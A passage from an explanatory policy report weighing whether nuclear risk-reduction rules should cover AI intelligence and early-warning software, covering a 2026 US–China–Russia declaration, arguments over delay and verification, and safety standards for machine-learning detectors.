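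Russia and the United States no longer have a treaty limiting their strategic nuclear forces. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" in a joint declaration (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The text does not mention AI, warning or alert levels. It also sets no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The promised talks could still take up alert notifications or crisis calls.

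### Should nuclear safety rules cover intelligence tools?

Many arms control specialists think current commitments apply too late in the process. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argued that none of the main international efforts on military AI adequately addressed decision-support software. Another of the association's articles called for a deep understanding of AI's effects on every system connected to nuclear command, and for applying the precautionary principle. An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing a machine from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) urged governments to use security agreements to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

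Others see more benefit in the software and worry about restricting it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could improve nuclear safety, planning and maintenance if people keep control of critical decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that faster processing of satellite and radar data could give leaders more time. Rules that delayed this processing could use up the time it saves. The Federation also warns that countries may have no way to verify that others keep humans in control.

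In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the US–China talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, not an arms-control negotiation. They recommend sending technical experts along with senior officials, and cite a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled.

The objection that safeguards cause delay is strong for missile launches, where leaders have minutes, but much weaker for strategic warning, which develops over hours to months. Testing systems and publishing their error rates take no time during a crisis because they can be done beforehand. Reassessing the evidence without the machine finding takes minutes. Checking with a second sensor may take hours, but at the correct probability of attack, even a three-hour wait would have been justified for Westland.

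Verification is a harder problem, at least for a treaty. Satellites cannot show whether an analyst studied an image before or after the software labelled it. Letting foreign inspectors examine a detector would help their government learn how to fool it. But a country can protect itself from its own false alarms without a treaty, and it benefits from doing so even if its adversary does nothing.

Nuclear weapon safety standards would also need adapting for machine-learning detectors. American designers use a limit of one in a billion for the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions. Showing by testing alone that a detector's error rate was below that limit would take about 3 billion test images without a mistake. Governments could instead adopt the principle that no single failure should be enough to cause a disaster.

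Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that rules agreed now could stay relevant for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. This responds to another objection, that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. The paper adds that companies have published some of their testing practices, which an agreement could cite more easily than secret military programmes. MacCarthy and Schonander also list AI reliability failures among the subjects that American and Chinese experts should discuss. The two governments could use ordinary lorries and cranes to compare ways of testing detectors on rare objects, without revealing how well their own software finds missile launchers.
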